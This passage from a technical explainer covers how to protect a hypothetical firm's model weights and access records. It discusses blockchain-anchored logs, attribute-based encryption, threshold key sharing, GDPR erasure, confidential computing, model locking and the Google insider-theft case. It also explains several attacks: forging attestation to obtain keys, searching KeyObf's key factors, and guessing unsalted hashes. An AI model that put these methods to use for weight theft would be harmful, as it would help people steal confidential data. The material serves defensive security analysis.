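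Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the changes to the last event, which has no later event to expose them. With Merkle trees, the recorder detected every edit, deletion and reordering and raised no false alarms. Only the anchored version detected forks, where the operator keeps two histories. In the fork test, a second recorder wrote an alternative history, and its roots never matched the published ones. Perfect scores are expected here, as in Amin's results, because correct hashing should produce them.

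Fork detection also requires the verifier to know which contract and sender's address belong to the firm, which the cryptography does not establish. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that the firm announce both in a signed statement. A firm that gave the auditor one address and the authority another could anchor a different history under each, and both histories would pass every check. The auditor and the authority can prevent this by comparing addresses once, which is much easier than comparing every summary.

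Like the logs described earlier, the recorder cannot detect events that never reached it or false ones written by an intruder who controls the machine. An operator who wants more time to edit can also anchor late, and only someone watching the schedule would notice.

### When something simpler is enough

Bindschaedler and colleagues also compare anchoring with the alternatives, by reasoning rather than experiment. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a firm that only wants to check its own staff. When two parties have agreed on an auditor in advance, a public transparency log or a time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. They see a public chain as justified when the parties have not agreed on any neutral intermediary.

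| Method | Whom the verifier has to trust | Where it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The firm and whoever controls the device | Internal checks on staff |
| Time-stamping service | The service | Proving that a record existed by a certain date |
| Log with witnesses | Enough of the witnesses | Parties who chose the witnesses together |
| Public blockchain | The chain's continued operation | Parties with no agreed intermediary |

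A time-stamping service signs a hash together with the time. It does not compare the hash with earlier ones, so a firm with two conflicting histories could get valid stamps for both, whereas a witness would refuse to sign the second. The CV firm knows its auditor and its authority, so a witnessed log gives it most of what it needs. For $20 a year it could add a public chain as another witness, mainly for disputes with parties it does not yet know.

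One such dispute might involve a rival who hired the departing engineer and claims to have built the same model independently. An anchored hash helps the firm less here than it may expect. *Is There a Trilemma Associated with Using Blockchain to Protect Trade Secrets?* (2019), an article from the law firm Winston & Strawn, points out that a time stamp can show that a company possessed a file on a certain date, but not that it owned the secret.

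### A scheme with two blockchains

Tian, Fan and Zhang (2026), in *Toward Secure and Auditable Data Sharing*, combine attribute-based encryption (ABE) with two permissioned chains. The companies that share data run a business chain, and a regulator's nodes take part in a separate one. In the CV firm's case the scheme would work like this:

1. A central authority sets up the encryption. Several attribute authorities issue keys for attributes such as "auditor" and "project 17".
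2. The firm encrypts a file with a data key and uploads it to IPFS, a file-sharing network in which a file's address is derived from its hash.
3. The firm encrypts the data key under an access rule. A contract on the business chain stores the result and the file's address, and software copies entries of interest to the regulator's chain.
4. When the auditor wants the file, a regulator's node does most of the decryption with her attribute key. It cannot finish, because the last step needs a secret number k that only she has.
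5. A contract on the regulator's chain logs her identity, the time and whether her attributes satisfied the rule.
6. Her computer uses k to recover the data key and then decrypts the file.

On a laptop processor, every cryptographic operation took less than a second with 100 attributes. The tests used an elliptic curve with 80-bit security, about as weak as a 1,024-bit RSA key, and a safe curve would be slower.

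The auditor can easily avoid the log in step 5. As in other ABE schemes, she holds a complete attribute key, so she can read the encrypted data key on the chain and do step 4 on her own computer without contacting the regulator's node. The regulator therefore sees only the readers who choose to go through its node.

Revocation has a similar problem. When an authority withdraws an attribute, it issues the user a new key containing a new random number, but the encrypted data keys don't depend on that number. A contractor who keeps his old key can still open whatever it opened before, and apparently new files as well. Tian and colleagues argue instead that an outdated key can no longer open the encrypted data keys, and they count it as an advantage that these stay unchanged. The central authority also holds a master secret that opens everything, even though there are several attribute authorities.

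In *Blockchain-enabled data governance for privacy-preserved sharing of confidential data*, Zhang and Datta show how a dishonest authority could cheat in an earlier multi-authority scheme. The authority waits until the others have published their public keys, calculates its own from theirs, and can then decrypt files without the attribute keys the access rule requires. Their version of the scheme makes every authority prove that it knows the secret behind its public key, and several parties generate the common starting values together. A contract handles access, the files are stored on IPFS, and the scheme hides both the access rule and the reader's attributes. However, it supports only rules that join attributes with AND. For "(auditor AND project 17) OR weights-custodian", the firm would have to encrypt the data key twice, once for each alternative.

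### Five nodes that log before they answer

The scheme can force a log entry only if the reader lacks a complete key until the entry exists. Suppose five organisations run a permissioned chain: the CV firm, its auditor, a trade association, a university and a notary. The firm splits the data key for the weights so that any three can rebuild it but any two learn nothing about it. It does this by hiding the key in a parabola, as in the "three of five" rule described earlier. If the key were the number 40, the firm could pick the curve 40 + 3x + 2x² and give each organisation's node one point on it.

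| Node | x | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 1 | 45 |
| Auditor | 2 | 54 |
| Trade association | 3 | 67 |
| University | 4 | 84 |
| Notary | 5 | 105 |

The nodes keep their shares on their own machines, outside the log that they all read. An engineer who needs the weights then goes through these steps:

1. She signs a request that names the file and includes a fresh public key.
2. A contract checks the request against the access rule and records it.
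3. Each node waits until the entry is final, meaning that the chain can no longer drop it, and encrypts its share with her public key.
4. Her computer decrypts three shares and combines them. With those of the first three nodes it computes 3 · 45 − 3 · 54 + 67 = 40.
5. She downloads the encrypted weights and opens them with the data key.

If at most two nodes are dishonest, at least one of her three shares came from an honest node, which released it only after the entry was final. So nobody who lacks the key can open the weights for the first time without leaving a record. The scheme still works with one node offline but stops with two offline, because a five-node chain that tolerates one dishonest node needs four nodes to agree before an entry is final.

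But the engineer now has the data key. She can open the file again next month, or give the key to someone else who has the encrypted file, and the chain will record nothing. The firm also had the whole key when it computed the shares, and could have kept a copy. The nodes can avoid this by generating a shared key pair together, so that no machine ever has the whole private key. The firm then encrypts the data key with the public key. Even so, the firm trained the model and had the weights in readable form before it encrypted them.

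Three colluding nodes can rebuild the key without any request. Requiring four of the five shares would mean that four nodes had to collude, but if two nodes lost their shares, the remaining three could no longer rebuild the key, as they can when three shares are enough. As with a split master key, nodes that share an administrator add little protection.

ABE could protect the firm against colluding nodes. The firm would first encrypt the data key under an access rule and then split that encrypted key among the nodes. Three colluding nodes would recover only the ABE ciphertext, and would still need somebody whose attributes satisfy the rule. An engineer with the right attributes would still need the nodes, so her access would be logged, unless she colluded with three of them. This arrangement makes better use of ABE than a public store of encrypted keys does, but adds some milliseconds to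 each opening.

### What the chain gives away

Every member of a permissioned chain can normally read its entries, and anyone can read a public one. Access rules are the most obvious leak. Zhang and Datta warn that a rule can identify the likely readers, on private ledgers as well as public ones. In the scheme of Tian and colleagues, other companies on the business chain could see that "weights-custodian" opens the CV firm's weights, and would know whose password to steal. If the chain also carries encrypted data keys, they stay on it, each new member receives a copy, and a thief could use them once somebody can break the encryption.

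The timing of entries can also reveal how busy a system is. The Flight Recorder seals a batch after every hundred events, so anchors appear more often when activity rises. A rival that sees the interval shrink from ten minutes to one may guess that a release is near. Publishing one root an hour, even when nothing has happened, removes this clue.

Published hashes are open to the same guessing as the hashes in an inclusion proof. Suppose the firm anchors its log every hour without adding random values, and only one record falls between six and seven on a Friday evening. The published root is then the hash of that record. A former engineer knows the format, which is something like "18:52, engineer 17, file 112". With 40 engineers, 200 files and 60 minutes there are

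40 · 200 · 60 = 480,000

possible records. A laptop that computes ten million hashes a second tries them all in a twentieth of a second, and the match tells him who opened what and when. If the hour contains two records, there are about 115 billion pairs, which takes a little over three hours. Busy hours are much safer, but quiet evenings are when unusual access tends to happen.

The remedy is again to put a random value, called a salt, in each record. The firm must keep the salt off the chain. With a salt of 16 bytes, the former engineer would have to try 2¹²⁸ values for every guess. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each event but mention no salt for the hash of those contents. An auditor who is allowed to see the record but not the contents could therefore test guesses about the contents if they are short or predictable.

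Nobody could guess 14 GB of model weights from an unsalted hash, but a criminal selling stolen weights could use the published hash to prove to buyers that they are genuine. A public record of what the model does would be worse. In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose auditing AI systems on a blockchain and acknowledge that publishing a model's complete reasoning would let rivals copy the model by distillation. They split the reasoning into segments so that no auditor can reconstruct the whole. The CV firm would run a similar risk by publishing CVs and their scores, which would also expose the applicants.

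### Permanent records and the right to erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have data about them erased. An access record that names an engineer is personal data, but a blockchain is designed to make entries permanent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, settled its position in July 2026 with the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*.

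The general rule is to keep personal data off the chain wherever storing it there would conflict with data protection principles, according to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), a detailed report from a trade publication. If an organisation cannot guarantee deletion at the end of the proper retention period, it should put no personal data on the chain at all. The guidelines discuss three ways to limit the damage when it cannot avoid doing so:

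- Encryption hides the data, and deleting the key later makes it unreadable, but only until somebody breaks the cipher.
- A hash must include a salt or a secret key. The Board generally considers plain hashes insufficient for a public chain, and even a salted hash still counts as personal data.
- A cryptographic commitment is a value that fixes some data without revealing it. If the commitment hides the data perfectly, what remains on the chain is useless once the organisation has deleted the data and the random value behind it.

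When someone asks for erasure and the blockchain entry cannot be removed, the organisation has to make the entry effectively anonymous by deleting any data stored outside the chain that could link it to a person. Where necessary, this includes copies that other parties hold.

An anchored Merkle tree suits this rule fairly well. Suppose an engineer has left and the firm no longer needs record 3 of the eight in the earlier example. The firm deletes the record and its salt, and has the auditor delete her copies, but keeps the hash A3. The other seven records still have valid inclusion proofs, the published root is unchanged, and without the salt nobody can test guesses about record 3. But the firm permanently loses its evidence of that access, and a theft can take years to discover. The GDPR lets the firm refuse erasure while it needs the record for a legal claim, so it has to decide how long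 a claim remains plausible.

In the Flight Recorder, the operator erases an event by destroying its encryption key. But the software derives the keys for a whole batch of events from one batch key, so anyone who has the batch key can recalculate the destroyed key. To erase the event, the operator must destroy or replace the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies the GDPR.

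The European Banking Federation's *EBF response to the European Data Protection Board's consultation* argued that companies can comply with the GDPR on a public chain by using off-chain storage, pseudonyms and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) mentions such proofs as a possible complement but does not recognise any technique as full compliance. It rejects the idea that a blockchain's permanence overrides the GDPR. It still prefers permissioned chains because they make it easier to say who is responsible, but it says the guidelines do not ban public ones.

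The same report says that wallet addresses, event logs and the stored data of smart contracts can all be personal data if they help to identify someone. Hourly anchoring largely avoids this problem because the firm posts every root from its own address, but the five-node scheme does not, because each request concerns one engineer. The firm could put only a salted hash of the request on the chain and send the full request directly to the five nodes, which would check it against the hash before releasing their shares. Each node would then hold a copy of the request that it would eventually have to delete.

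## Protecting the data while the system is running

The measures described so far protect the CV firm's files until somebody opens them. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry association, distinguishes three states of data. Data at rest is in storage, like the 14 GB of weights on the rented disks. Data in transit is crossing a network, such as when it is sent to the auditor. Data in use is being processed.

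Encryption works well for data in storage and on networks, but a program normally cannot compute with encrypted numbers. To score a CV, the server turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, so it needs the unencrypted values. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, therefore treats full decryption as a requirement for running a model. ABE does not change this, because it only determines who can recover the data key. Even SECNEURON, which encrypts a model in parts, decrypts every part that the customer uses.

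While the ranking service runs, a readable copy of the weights sits in the server's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists who could read it with enough privileges: the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one server among several customers), another customer on the same machine, and anyone with physical access.

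The engineers need readable copies too. They have to read the code to fix it, and they have to look at the application and the recruiters' earlier decisions to find out why the model ranked a good applicant last.

### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing protects the copy of the data in the server's memory. The software runs in a hardware-protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that should keep out even the machine's owner. Intel's older SGX technology protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. NVIDIA offers similar protection on its recent GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic.

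At the CV firm, it would work like this:

1. **Preparation.** The firm builds a fixed software package with the operating system and the ranking program. It computes the package's hash, called a measurement, and adds it to a list of approved measurements on its key server.
2. **Launch.** The cloud host starts the package in a protected virtual machine. The processor hashes the software as it loads, and encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the host never has.
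3. **Remote attestation.** The processor signs a report that contains the measurement. The signature traces back to the chip's maker, so the key server can check that the report came from a genuine chip. The GPU signs a report of its own.
4. **Key release.** The key server compares the measurement with its list. If it finds a match, it sends the data key in a form that only this protected machine can open, and writes an access record.
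5. **Decryption.** The processor decrypts the weights inside the protected area and encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, which decrypts them into its own memory. The host handles only encrypted data.

In another design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, only the GPU can obtain the key, and the main processor passes along data it cannot read.

Here the key server releases the key only to approved software, whereas key servers usually control which people may have a key. If the host's administrator adds a line to the ranking program that saves the weights to disk, the program's measurement changes and the server does not release the key.

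But the engineers write the approved software, so one of them could put the same line into the next official version. The key server would accept that version once somebody added its measurement to the list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite advice from RAND, a research institute, that for the most sensitive models somebody should audit and sign the code in advance. They add that the owner of such a model may want to make the weights inaccessible even to itself from the start of training. That would be excessive for a CV-ranking model, but the firm could require two people to approve each new measurement.

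NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which describes a supplier's model running on a customer's machines, lists other gaps. Whoever administers the key-release service can defeat the whole arrangement. A flaw in the approved program can leak the weights, and a program that logs its inputs in an ordinary file writes the applicants' CVs outside the protected area. The host can also switch the machine off.

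Protected machines also block debugging tools, since those tools could read the memory. The machines therefore suit the finished ranking service much better than the engineers' daily work.

### How much slower a protected model runs

The slowdown comes mainly from moving data and commands between chips, because confidential mode encrypts that traffic. Asad and Grunseid found that the arithmetic inside the GPU runs at its usual speed.

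In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested Mistral-7B, a model about the size of the CV firm's, on one rented GPU. At ten requests a second, output fell 15%, from 1,459 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second in ordinary mode to 1,239 in confidential mode. The paper reports 17.7% because it divides the difference by the lower number. Users waited 21.8% longer for the first token in confidential mode. A model with 30 billion parameters lost 17% of its output and reached its maximum load earlier. The researchers suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

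*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a performance loss of under 10% on a similar GPU, and the loss shrank as the model handled more text at once. Asad and Grunseid, whose company sells confidential computing, tested NVIDIA's newer B200 GPU and showed how much performance depends on the software.

| Task on B200 GPUs | Slowdown in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, standard software | 35–39% |
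| Running a model on one GPU, adapted software | under 1% |
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The gap between the first two rows arises largely because each command the main processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a test program that imitates one step of text generation with about 181 commands, the step took 2.6 milliseconds in ordinary mode and 6.4 in confidential mode. When the program bundled all the commands into one, the step took 2.50 and 2.59 milliseconds respectively. Bundling does not help with training on several GPUs, where the slowdown comes from encrypting the heavy traffic between them.

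The CV firm's model fits on one GPU, so the firm avoids traffic between GPUs. The encrypted link to a B200 carries about 10 GB a second, so loading the 14 GB of weights would take about a second and a half. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation and start-up take.

### Attacks on the protected area

Memory chips sit outside the processor, so the processor encrypts the data it stores in them. Three attacks published since autumn 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and the memory.

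In September 2025, KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham announced Battering RAM, an attack that uses a board costing less than 50 euros to break the protection of both Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV. On Intel's chips, the researchers could read and change protected memory at will. The attack leaves no trace, so even a perfect tamper-evident log on that server would not show it. KU Leuven says an attacker might get to the motherboard through data-centre maintenance staff or state surveillance.

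WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes the memory traffic. The equipment costs less than $1,000 second-hand, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The attack extracted the key that an SGX machine uses to sign its attestation reports, which took 45 minutes according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

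Researchers at the same two universities then extended the method to servers with newer DDR5 memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with every security update. Their equipment again cost under $1,000, though earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They also obtained signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's recent Zen 5 processors, and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work without any protection.

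Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 MB, and the company changed it to cover up to a terabyte.

A stolen attestation key does more damage than one server whose data an attacker can read. Whoever has the key can sign a report that falsely identifies an ordinary computer as a protected machine running the approved software. If the CV firm's key server checks only the signature and the measurement, it will send the data key to that computer, and the access record will show a normal release. The thief doesn't need physical access to the firm's servers. If he can reach the key server, he can buy a suitable server, extract its attestation key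 at home, and use it to get the data key for encrypted weights he copied from storage.

The firm can reduce this risk by releasing keys only to specific machines that it knows are in a guarded data centre. Intel recommends that users find out who physically controls a machine, and says the owner can prove this with the machine's certificates. Chuang and colleagues report that several services have begun checking where machines are located since the attack.

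Intel and AMD do not regard these attacks as flaws to fix. Intel replied to Battering RAM and WireTap that its memory encryption never promised full protection against physical attackers, but that an integrity feature on newer processors gives some extra protection against methods like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position on DDR5 servers in its *TEE.fail* (2025), and Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors. AMD plans no fixes either, according to its notices *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

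This position is reasonable for a large cloud company, where few people can open a server and cameras may watch those who do. It is much less reassuring when a customer or an auditor keeps the protected copy on their own site, because the adversary then has physical control of the server. Suppliers want confidential computing partly for such copies. RAND's advice for the most sensitive weights also calls for protection against physical attacks, which Intel and AMD do not promise on these servers.

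Some attacks need no extra hardware. One is Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that on AMD processors it lets a malicious cloud host read a protected machine's memory and forge its attestation. The chips relied on the motherboard's start-up software to lock certain memory settings, although AMD's threat model treats that software as untrusted. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* mentions only a risk to the protected machine's integrity. In this case the company did announce firmware fixes.

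Side-channel attacks gather information from by-products of a computation, such as its timing. Two toolkits, TDXRay for Intel's protected machines and SNPeek for AMD's, let a malicious host collect such information. TDXRay traces which parts of memory a program uses, but not their contents. AMD classes all these techniques as known and outside the protection SEV-SNP offers, and advises developers to use constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on secret data. The CV firm's weights are probably not the main worry, because a typical model reads all its weights in the same order for every CV, so the pattern of memory use reveals little about their values. A program that looks up each word of a CV in a table could reveal more about the applicant.

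| Attack | What the attacker needs | Adversary at the CV firm |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Access to the motherboard of the server that runs the model | System administrator or technician at the cloud host; an outside recipient who hosts a protected copy |
| WireTap, TEE.fail | Access to the motherboard of any suitable server | The same people, and an outside thief with a server of his own |
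| Fabricked | Control of the host's start-up software | System administrator at the cloud host |
| TDXRay, SNPeek | Control of the host's software | System administrator at the cloud host |

These attacks are irrelevant to an engineer with access, who can already read the weights, and to a competitor who only uses the product.

### Models that work only with a secret

Confidential computing does not protect a readable copy that has left the protected area. Model locking is meant to make such a copy useless by changing the model so that it works properly only with a secret the firm keeps elsewhere.

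Earlier locks often failed when somebody trained the model further, which firms do routinely to adapt it to new data. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested three of these locks in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), using an image-recognition task with 100 categories. After further training, the models still reached 76% to 87% accuracy without their keys.

Their own method, ADALOC, works as follows:

1. The firm ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights and selects the top 5%.
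2. It stores these weights separately as the key and replaces them with zeros in the model.
3. To run the model, an authorised user puts the missing weights back.
4. Any further training changes only the weights in the key, so the rest of the model stays as useless without them as before.

On the same task, ADALOC's model was right 88.9% of the time with the key and 1.02% without it, where guessing gives 1%. The accuracy of a model that sorts news articles into four topics, which is closer to the CV firm's work, fell from 87.2% with the key to 25.3% without it. However, the restriction on training reduces accuracy. When classifying tweets, one language model reached 74.5% after ordinary training but 66.2% when only the key could change.

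The researchers then simulated an attacker who has the locked model and 20% of the data for the task, and who retrains the model to repair it. The attacker reached at most 28.3% and 26.6% accuracy on two tasks with ten categories, where guessing gives 10%, and 6.1% on a task with 100 categories. Authorised users reached about 89% to 93% on these tasks.

This result is encouraging but narrow. A thief who took the CV firm's training data along with the locked weights would have all of the data. The tests covered models that classify images and text, but not models that generate text or attackers who exploit knowing how ADALOC chooses the key. The paper proves that zeroing the largest 5% of the weights in every layer lowers an upper limit on how much the model's outputs can vary, multiplying it by 0.95 or less for each layer. After 50 layers, the limit is at most 8% of its original value. This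 helps explain why a locked model performs badly, but it does not show that repairing one is hard.

The key is also large. At five per cent of the CV firm's weights, it is about 700 MB, all of which has to stay secret while the model runs. Wang, Ma and colleagues propose keeping it in a trusted execution environment, so anyone who can break into that environment can take the key.

### A lock that an attacker can search

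*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes KeyObf, a scheme for models that run on customers' devices, which needs no special hardware. KeyObf multiplies the weights of some layers by a secret number, which makes the results wrong until a later step undoes the change. If the secret number is 0.25, the later step has to multiply by 4. KeyObf splits this 4 into a factor stored in the model, say 0.2, and a key factor, 20, which customers receive in an encrypted file. It also obfuscates the model file (makes it hard to understand) by renaming operations, adding fake connections and hiding the weights inside the program.

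The models lost almost no accuracy for authorised users, but the average running time across six image models rose from 209 to 391 milliseconds. Obfuscation caused nearly all of the increase. A standard analysis tool could still extract 48.9% of the weights.

Song and colleagues also tested how much of the model's accuracy an attacker could recover by searching for the key factors. The attacker had 100 labelled pictures and could try up to 2,000 combinations, keeping those that made the model more accurate. A trial succeeded if the attacker recovered at least 90% of the model's original 72.6% accuracy.

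| Number of key factors | Successful trials | Average accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 71.1% |
| 10 | 3 of 3 | 68.2% |
| 22 | 1 of 3 | 63.9% |
| 44 | 0 of 3 | 52.6% |
| 88 | 0 of 3 | 7.2% |
| 352 | 0 of 3 | 1.9% |

The full scheme uses 352 factors, which looks safe in this test. But 2,000 tries is a small number for someone who has the model on their own computer and can keep searching for months.

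The scheme's formulas also suggest a shorter attack. The 352 factors belong to only ten places in the model, and at each place every stored factor times its key factor gives the same number. For example, if one place has the stored factors 0.2 and 0.1 and the key factors 20 and 40, both products are 4. An attacker who extracts the stored factors therefore needs only the number 4 to calculate both key factors, and only ten such numbers for the whole model. That is as many unknowns as in the search that succeeded three times out of three. The published test did not give the attacker this information.

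KeyObf is also vulnerable to its own customers. It encrypts the key factors in the customer's file with AES but decrypts them on the customer's device, where the customer could read them from memory. All customers of a model get the same factors, so one who publishes them unlocks the model for everybody. Song and colleagues assume that authorised users do not share their keys, and they leave revocation to future work.

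### Why a lock is not encryption

Strict encryption relies on an explicitly stated problem that researchers have tried for years to solve. For the pairing-based schemes described earlier, one such problem is recovering a from g^a. For AES, decades of public attempts have found no practical attack faster than trying the keys. Decrypting with a key that is wrong in a single bit produces noise, so an attacker cannot tell when a guess is close.

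A nearly correct key can restore much of a locked model's accuracy. In one version of KeyObf, the model kept at least 90% of its original accuracy when all its key factors were wrong by up to about 20%. In another, the margin was 3% to 5%. An attacker can therefore find a working key by repeatedly guessing and keeping the better guesses. The attacker also doesn't need the original weights, only a model that works about as well, and may be able to train one.

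The word "key" can hide this difference. Wang, Ma and colleagues state that ADALOC's key is not cryptographic. The evidence for either lock consists of attacks its designers tried, and a better attack could appear at any time. A lock may still discourage a customer with little time or skill. The CV firm could add one to an encrypted copy, but should not use it in place of encryption.

### Computing on encrypted data

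Homomorphic encryption avoids the readable copy by computing on encrypted data. The hidden values in pairing-based encryption already allow a simple version, because multiplying two of them adds the numbers they hide. Fully homomorphic schemes allow both addition and multiplication, as often as necessary. A model's calculations are mostly additions and multiplications, and the schemes approximate the rest. The server would multiply encrypted CVs by encrypted weights and produce an encrypted score that only the keyholder could read. The security of these schemes generally rests on lattice problems, so this is encryption in the strict sense.

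The obstacle is computational overhead, which Song and colleagues put at several orders of magnitude above ordinary computing. Even a thousandfold slowdown would turn a one-second answer into a wait of almost 17 minutes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that the technique was not ready for the scale and speed of commercial AI. One experiment that Song and colleagues cite ran ResNet-20, an image model with about 270,000 parameters. The CV firm's model is about 26,000 times larger.

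Homomorphic encryption also leaves the model's structure visible, including the order of its operations. To keep the weights secret from the cloud host, the firm has to hold the decryption key and decrypt every score itself before the recruiter can see it.

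## Leaks by people allowed to open the data

The CV firm lets its engineer open the weights file, so she can take the weights to a rival without breaking the encryption or reading a server's memory. Her case involves four distinct things that everyday language treats as one.

*Permission* is what the firm allows a person to do, such as opening the weights to test them. *Access* happens when that person's computer obtains the data key and decrypts the file. *Copying* means making another instance of the contents, whether as a file, a photograph of the screen or notes from memory. *Use* is whatever somebody then does with the contents, such as training a competing model.

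Encryption controls only who can open the data. Attribute-based encryption (ABE) can cryptographically enforce part of a permission, such as "engineer AND project 17", but not "for testing only", because it restricts nothing once the user has the data key. An access record covers only events that pass through the system writing it. The key server can record that it released a key to an engineer, and software on her laptop can record a transfer to a memory stick. If she photographs the screen and a rival uses the data on its own computers, neither system records the photograph or the use.

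### Linwei Ding and Google's files

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer for its AI data centres and allowed him to read confidential documents about their hardware, their software and the models they supported. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google required two-factor logins, logged employees' file transfers, ran a data loss prevention system to monitor what left the network, and limited access to the most sensitive documents to staff whose duties related to them.

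ABE would have done little to protect the documents Ding needed for his job, since his key would have satisfied the access rule. It might have kept him out of others. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm (3)* (2026) reports that his lawyers argued at trial that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied. If so, the access rules were too loose, and Google could have tightened them on an ordinary file server.

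Ding began uploading on 21 May 2022. He copied text from Google's documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and sent them to a personal Google Cloud account. By 2 May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000 files containing confidential information. The Wire China reports that the total at trial was over 14,000 pages, including 4,374 screenshots. The trade secrets in them covered chips, the machines built around them, networking and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. They were specifications and design documents, which are much more like the CV firm's technical file than its model weights.

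Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that copying and pasting the text through the Notes application removed details that the loss prevention system relied on, such as the author and the internal folder. Encryption could not have helped, because Ding was copying readable text from his own screen. Google's ordinary logs recorded the uploads, and Ding did not alter them, so a tamper-evident log would have held the same entries.

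Meanwhile he was preparing to leave. In June 2022 a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, offered to make him chief technology officer. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and on 24 November he pitched it to investors in Beijing. One Zhisuan document described Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. The Wire China reports that there were 66 files and that some contained information about employees, which made investigators suspect he might change jobs and recruit colleagues. On 8 December an investigator called him. Ding said he wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave, then signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. The investigator closed the case.

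By then the log already held a year of earlier uploads. The problem was that nobody had searched it, not that its integrity had failed. A rule requiring a search of a person's whole history after any confirmed upload would probably have exposed him three weeks earlier.

The building's entry records were wrong because an intern scanned Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, at Ding's request, to make it appear that he was in the office. A tamper-evident log would have kept these false scans unchanged. Google compared badge scans with the locations of employees' logins, but according to The Wire China this check failed to flag the mismatch.

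Ding resigned on 26 December. Two days later he tried to open a series of internal documents, and Google's ordinary access controls blocked him from opening some of them. That night someone outside the company told Google about his pitch in Beijing. Google suspended his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, more than nineteen months after the first one.

The next morning he deleted thousands of PDF files from his work laptop and emptied the trash, and Google's activity logs recorded that too. Here it did matter that he couldn't alter the log. Storing the log on another machine is enough to protect it from an engineer. Tamper evidence becomes important if the thief administers the log server or has help from someone who does.

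Cutting off his access did not remove the copies in his personal account, where the FBI found more than 1,000 files on 13 January 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he had also downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer in December 2023.

The dates also show why a firm needs to keep its access records for more than six months. Ding's main series of uploads ended almost eight months before Google found it. A firm that deleted access records after six months, the minimum the AI Act sets for a system's operating logs, would have found only the 66 files from December. So would a firm that reviewed only a departing employee's last 90 days of activity.

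### What the trial turned on

On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury took about three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. His defence reportedly argued that the documents did not qualify as trade secrets and that he had copied them as notes for his own career. Neither argument depended on Google's logs being false, so stronger proof that the logs were genuine would probably have added nothing. Such proof could matter more when the company itself is under suspicion, for example when an authority asks whether it hid a leak of applicants' data.

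Access records also could not have settled what Ding intended. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the documents to anyone or opened them after uploading them. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused a new trial. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes the judge as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company.

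Economic espionage also requires that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August, Chhabria found insufficient evidence of this and overturned the seven economic espionage counts, but left the theft convictions in place (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September, he sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. The US State Department has also sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

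### A hundred false alarms a day

Nobody could read all of Google's logs. One Google system captures about 3 trillion data points a day, and the software that tracks uploads and downloads records 6 million events. A former US defence official quoted by The Wire China called the company's work on insider threats "horrific".

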